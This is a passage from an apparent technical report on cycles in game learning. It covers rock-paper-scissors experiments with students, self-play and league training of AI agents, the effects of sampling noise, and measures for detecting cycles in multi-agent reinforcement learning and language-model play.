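In the third experiment, reported in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014), 60 groups of six students played 300 rounds each. Students were paired at random within their group each round, and afterwards learned only their opponent's move and their own payoff. A loss paid 0, a tie 1 and a win between 1.1 and 100, depending on the group. In this report's notation, l is 1 and w ranges from 0.1 to 99.

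The state of a group is the number of players choosing each action, which can be plotted as a point on a triangular grid. Wang and colleagues measured the angle by which this point turned around the centre in each round, then averaged the angles over all rounds. They left out one group whose players hardly ever changed their action.

| Win payoff w | Turns per round | Rounds per turn | Turns per round in the response model |
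|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 32 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 37 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.031 | 32 | 0.030 |
| 8 | 0.022 | 45 | 0.018 |
| 99 | 0.018 | 56 | 0.017 |

The average rotation was significantly positive at every payoff, although 11 of the 59 groups had net rotation in the opposite direction. The rotation didn't fade and was slightly faster in the second half of the session. It didn't depend significantly on w, even though in theory the equilibrium is unstable below w = 1 and stable above it.

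That result is weaker evidence against the theory than it may seem, because a change in stability affects the size of the swings much more than their speed. Cason and colleagues describe an experiment by Hoffman, Suetens, Nowak and Gneezy that measured size. In each of 30 sessions, eight players played 100 rounds with w at 0.1, 1 or 3. When w was 1 or 3, the average distance from equilibrium was about what chance would produce. It was larger at 0.1, the unstable case.

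The last column of the table comes from a simple model of how the players reacted. Winners tended to repeat their action. When w was 1 or more, losers were most likely to switch to the action that would have beaten their opponent's last move. Wang and colleagues estimated the probability of each reaction after a win, a tie and a loss, and a model using only these probabilities reproduced the rotation. A model in which players look only at their own previous action predicted almost no rotation.

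This model makes it possible to say which kind of cycle the players were on. In a large population that follows it, one round multiplies a small deviation from the centre by at most

(pW + 2pT + pL)/3

where pW, pT and pL are the probabilities of the most common reaction after a win, a tie and a loss. If none of them exceeds one half, at least a third of every deviation disappears in each round.

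Suppose winners repeat their action half of the time, losers switch to the action that beats the opponent's last move 40% of the time, and the remaining probabilities are split evenly. A deviation then shrinks to 7% of its size after one round, yet random fluctuations still produce a net rotation of about 0.02 turns per round. The group jumps around the triangle almost at random, with a slight bias in one direction, so "32 rounds per turn" need not describe a period. If people follow this rule, their cycle is a heavily damped quasi-cycle with hardly any rhythm, and it would shrink in larger groups.

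The same numbers explain why Cason and colleagues found no rotation in the stable game with separate rounds. At 0.027 turns per round, a period with 19 transitions contains only half a turn. Each treatment had 30 such periods. If the rotation varied as much as in the 300-round sessions, the standard error of its average would be about 0.02, so an effect of this size could easily go unnoticed.

### Self-play and leagues of past opponents

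AI agents can fall into cycles when they learn by playing against copies of themselves, a method called self-play. In complex games, strategies can beat one another in a circle. In a real-time strategy game, for example, an early attack may beat rapid expansion, which may beat cautious defence, which may beat the early attack. An agent that trains only against its latest version learns whichever strategy beats that version, and can forget how to beat earlier ones.

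Fictitious self-play counters this by training the agent against a uniform mixture of all its past versions, much as fictitious play responds to an opponent's entire history. However, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that the agent then spends many games on opponents that are now too weak to teach it anything. Prioritized fictitious self-play therefore weights past opponents according to the agent's probability p of beating them. A weight of (1 − p) raised to some power favours the hardest opponents, and a weight of p(1 − p) favours those of about equal strength.

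DeepMind's AlphaStar made training in a league of current and past agents well known in 2019, when it reached the level of the best human players of the strategy game StarCraft II. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for using such a pool, which is that it keeps exposing an agent to strategies it might otherwise forget.

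Leagues have since become a routine part of training. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner faces its own past versions 75% of the time and one of 20 fixed policies otherwise. Training stores about 55 past versions, and recent ones are more likely to be chosen.

The design of the pool affects stability. If opponents are drawn uniformly from all past versions of the agent, each new version carries less weight as the history grows, so the agent's target moves more and more slowly. A pool that keeps only recent versions resembles the limited memory of Burridge's agents and could sustain a cycle in the same way, but his threshold can't be applied numerically because a learning agent updates so differently.

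Even with a full history, the mixture of all past versions, rather than the latest network, should approach equilibrium in a zero-sum game.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used the same idea to evolve programs that fight for control of a simulated computer in the game Core War. A language model writes and mutates the programs, and each new champion must do well in an environment with all previous champions. Programs evolved against a single opponent were specialists. Together they defeated or matched 283 of 294 programs written by people, but any one of them defeated only about 28%. As the history grew, the champions became more general. Kumar and colleagues included the history because earlier work had found that it prevents cycles, so the gain in generality doesn't measure cycling.

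Training against past versions of an agent doesn't always help. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compared training against the current policy with training against stored policies in the card game Big 2. The agent trained against the current policy won 43.5% of its games against the strongest of three scripted opponents, and the agent trained against stored policies won 40.6%. The suggested reason is that in a short training run, games against old versions use up time on mistakes the agent no longer makes.

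Results inside a league can also mislead, because an agent's rank depends on which opponents are in the pool. In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), 20 agents from several training recipes played one another and four outside opponents: a random player, a rule-based program and two language models. The same recipe ranked first against each outside opponent but near the bottom in the playoff among the trained agents. That recipe had kept playing fixed opponents during training. This is a failure to generalize and doesn't require a cycle.

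### What counts as a sample

Sampling noise enters these systems at several points. An agent improves its policy with gradient steps, each based on a finite number of games or episodes. The opponents in those games are drawn at random from the pool. The agents also choose actions at random, partly to explore.

In the league in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026), the learner plays 16 self-play games at a time, and the pool gains a new snapshot every 200 updates. These numbers allow a rough estimate of the sampling noise. If the pool contained equal numbers of three strategies that beat each other in a circle, and all were equally likely to be chosen, the share of one strategy among 16 opponents would typically differ from one third by 12 percentage points. The average payoff of a reply that always beats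 one strategy and loses to another would have a standard deviation of 0.20, just as for a learner with N = 16.

This league also has to estimate each opponent's weight, p(1 − p), where p is the learner's win rate against that opponent in their last 32 games. An opponent that the learner beats 90% of the time should get a weight of 0.09, but chance results in 32 games make the estimate vary by about 0.04. The weights of nearly equal opponents are much less affected, because p(1 − p) hardly changes near p = 0.5.

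Sampling noise can create the appearance of a cycle. Researchers often check for cycles by saving versions of an agent during training and having them play each other. If three versions are equally strong and each pair plays one game without ties, they will appear to beat one another in a circle a quarter of the time. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from 50% takes about 400 games per pair, or about 312,000 games for all pairs of 40 versions.

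### Measuring cycles from the agents' own trajectories

Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to find cycles without playing versions against each other. They record how the agents' parameters change over a long training run, discard the beginning, and apply four measures to the rest:

- the long-run distribution of the parameters, and a single number for its spread;
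- the largest Lyapunov exponent, estimated from pairs of similar past states;
- a recurrence plot, which marks every pair of times at which the parameters were nearly the same and displays a regular cycle as evenly spaced diagonal stripes;
- the correlation dimension, which is near 0 for a point and near 1 for a loop.

They applied these measures to independent deep Q-networks, agents that each train a neural network to estimate the value of every action without accounting for the other agent's learning. The table gives averages over eight runs.

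| Game | Spread | Largest Lyapunov exponent | Correlation dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | about 0 | 0.44 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.55 | about 0 | 0.63 |
| Chicken | 0.12 | about 0 | 0.76 |
| Matching Pennies | 2.35 | 0.039 | 1.15 |
| Simple Spread (three agents) | 0.96 | about 0 | 0.44 |

Matching Pennies, the only zero-sum game in the set, stands out on all three numerical measures, and its recurrence plot has the regular stripes of a cycle. So the measures detect cycling where theory expects it, but they are less good at distinguishing between kinds of cycles.

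Rudd-Jones and colleagues treat the prisoner's dilemma as a fixed point and Simple Spread, a cooperative task in which agents spread out over landmarks, as a quasi-cycle. Both have the same correlation dimension and Lyapunov exponent, so the distinction depends on the spread and the appearance of the recurrence plot. A positive Lyapunov exponent is hard to interpret in noisy data, because random updates push neighbouring paths apart even when the underlying system is stable.

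A quasi-cycle's long-run distribution is densest at the centre, whereas they expect it to be a smeared ring. A ring in a training run is therefore better evidence for a limit cycle than their description implies.

The paper's most relevant experiment on sampling varies how much the agents explore at the end of training. The system settled at a fixed point without random exploration, cycled with a little, and lost the pattern in noise with more. Noise may be sustaining the cycle, but exploration also changes the policies themselves. An agent that never explores always plays its highest-valued action, so unless its values are exactly tied, it cannot be playing the mixed equilibrium of Matching Pennies. Without exploration, the system may have settled somewhere other than that equilibrium.

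The effect of the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, is unclear too. Rudd-Jones and colleagues report that cycling fades as the discount factor approaches 1, but the clearest limit cycle in their recurrence plots occurs at 0.99.

Rudd-Jones and colleagues also compared the networks with simpler learners. Table-based Q-learning and policy-gradient learning with small steps roughly followed the replicator equation, whereas the networks spiralled outwards in Matching Pennies. Finite steps, sampling noise and the network's approximation errors could each cause the outward spiral. They did not vary the batch size, and none of their games was rock-paper-scissors.

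### Language models in cyclic games

In a repeated game, a language model with fixed weights can adapt only to what is in its prompt. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), six models played 50-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against one another and against themselves. The study classifies each move as a stay, an upgrade to the action that beats the player's previous one, or a downgrade to the action that loses to it. A player with a surplus of upgrades rotates from rock to paper to scissors.

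The measure alone cannot show whether that rotation is a response to the opponent. It also requires long records, because even when upgrades and downgrades are equally likely, their shares in a 50-round match typically differ by about 12 percentage points.

Some models alternate between actions for reasons unrelated to the game. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), pairs of untrained agents played ten rounds of four different games. Without communication, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents switched actions after every round. They did this even in Harmony, where one action is best whatever the partner does. No adaptive learner would cycle there, so the pattern must come from the models themselves.

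Training against an adapting opponent is closer to the learning studied here. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) trained a language model on a game between a hider and a seeker. In one run, the model played 20 matches in each role against a frozen copy of itself and was then updated 300 times on the results. Performance rose and fell across six checkpoints, but this uneven learning curve is not a cycle. The opponent's moves were fixed in the data, so mutual adaptation cannot be the cause.

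A later version alternated between playing and updating. Each stage collected four 50-round matches per role against the previous version of the model, then made 75 updates. All 75 reused the same 400 rounds, so any sampling error in those rounds pushed every update in the same direction. The study also compared group sizes of 4 and 16, where group size is the number of answers the model generates and compares for each situation. A larger group measures the model's own options more precisely but adds no data on the opponent's play. Each run had only three stages, so a cycle would be hard to recognize.

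Two other methods represent past opponents as text or code. In *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026), a language model condenses an opponent's K past policies into one written policy meant to represent an equal mixture of them, and another call finds the best response to it. This removes sampling error but introduces errors from the wording of the summary.

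*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) has a language model write programs that play 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, with the instruction to win as many rounds as possible. Taken literally, this goal makes a tie as bad as a loss, as in Shapley's game. If two programs adapt to each other with this goal, their play need not converge, even on average.

### Which evidence points to sampling

*DiffFP* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why self-play may fail to converge. Strategies that beat each other in a circle can cause persistent cycles, while poor local solutions or a limited network can stall progress even in games without such a circle. Sampling noise is a third possible cause, best studied in small games with a known equilibrium.

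*Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) reports one such test of evolution strategies, which improve a policy by trying out a population of random variants. Each variant plays only a random sample of the opposing population. In three-action rock-paper-scissors, plain evolution strategies ended slightly farther from the equilibrium than they started, with a KL divergence of 0.088, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.24 in the strategy simplex. Optimistic gradient learning ended at about 0.002.

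The paper's own method scores each variant partly against an anchor, a fixed reference opponent that it replaces only when the variants have improved enough. The method ended about 0.018 from the equilibrium. With a population of 50 instead of 100, the learners stayed noisier and farther from the equilibrium.

This comparison is the most direct evidence among the trained systems that smaller samples keep learners away from equilibrium. But two sample sizes are too few to check whether the distance from equilibrium falls as 1/√N. The comparison also used the stabilized method, so it provides little evidence about whether sampling caused the plain method to fail.

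Deep reinforcement learning lacks a controlled test of batch size. Such a test would train the same agents on the same cyclic game with 16 times as many episodes per update, keeping the learning rate and the number of updates fixed. A quasi-cycle should shrink to about a quarter of its size, while a limit cycle produced by the payoffs or the finite steps should keep most of its size. Repeating the test with a table of action values instead of a network would show how much of the remaining cycle comes from the network.
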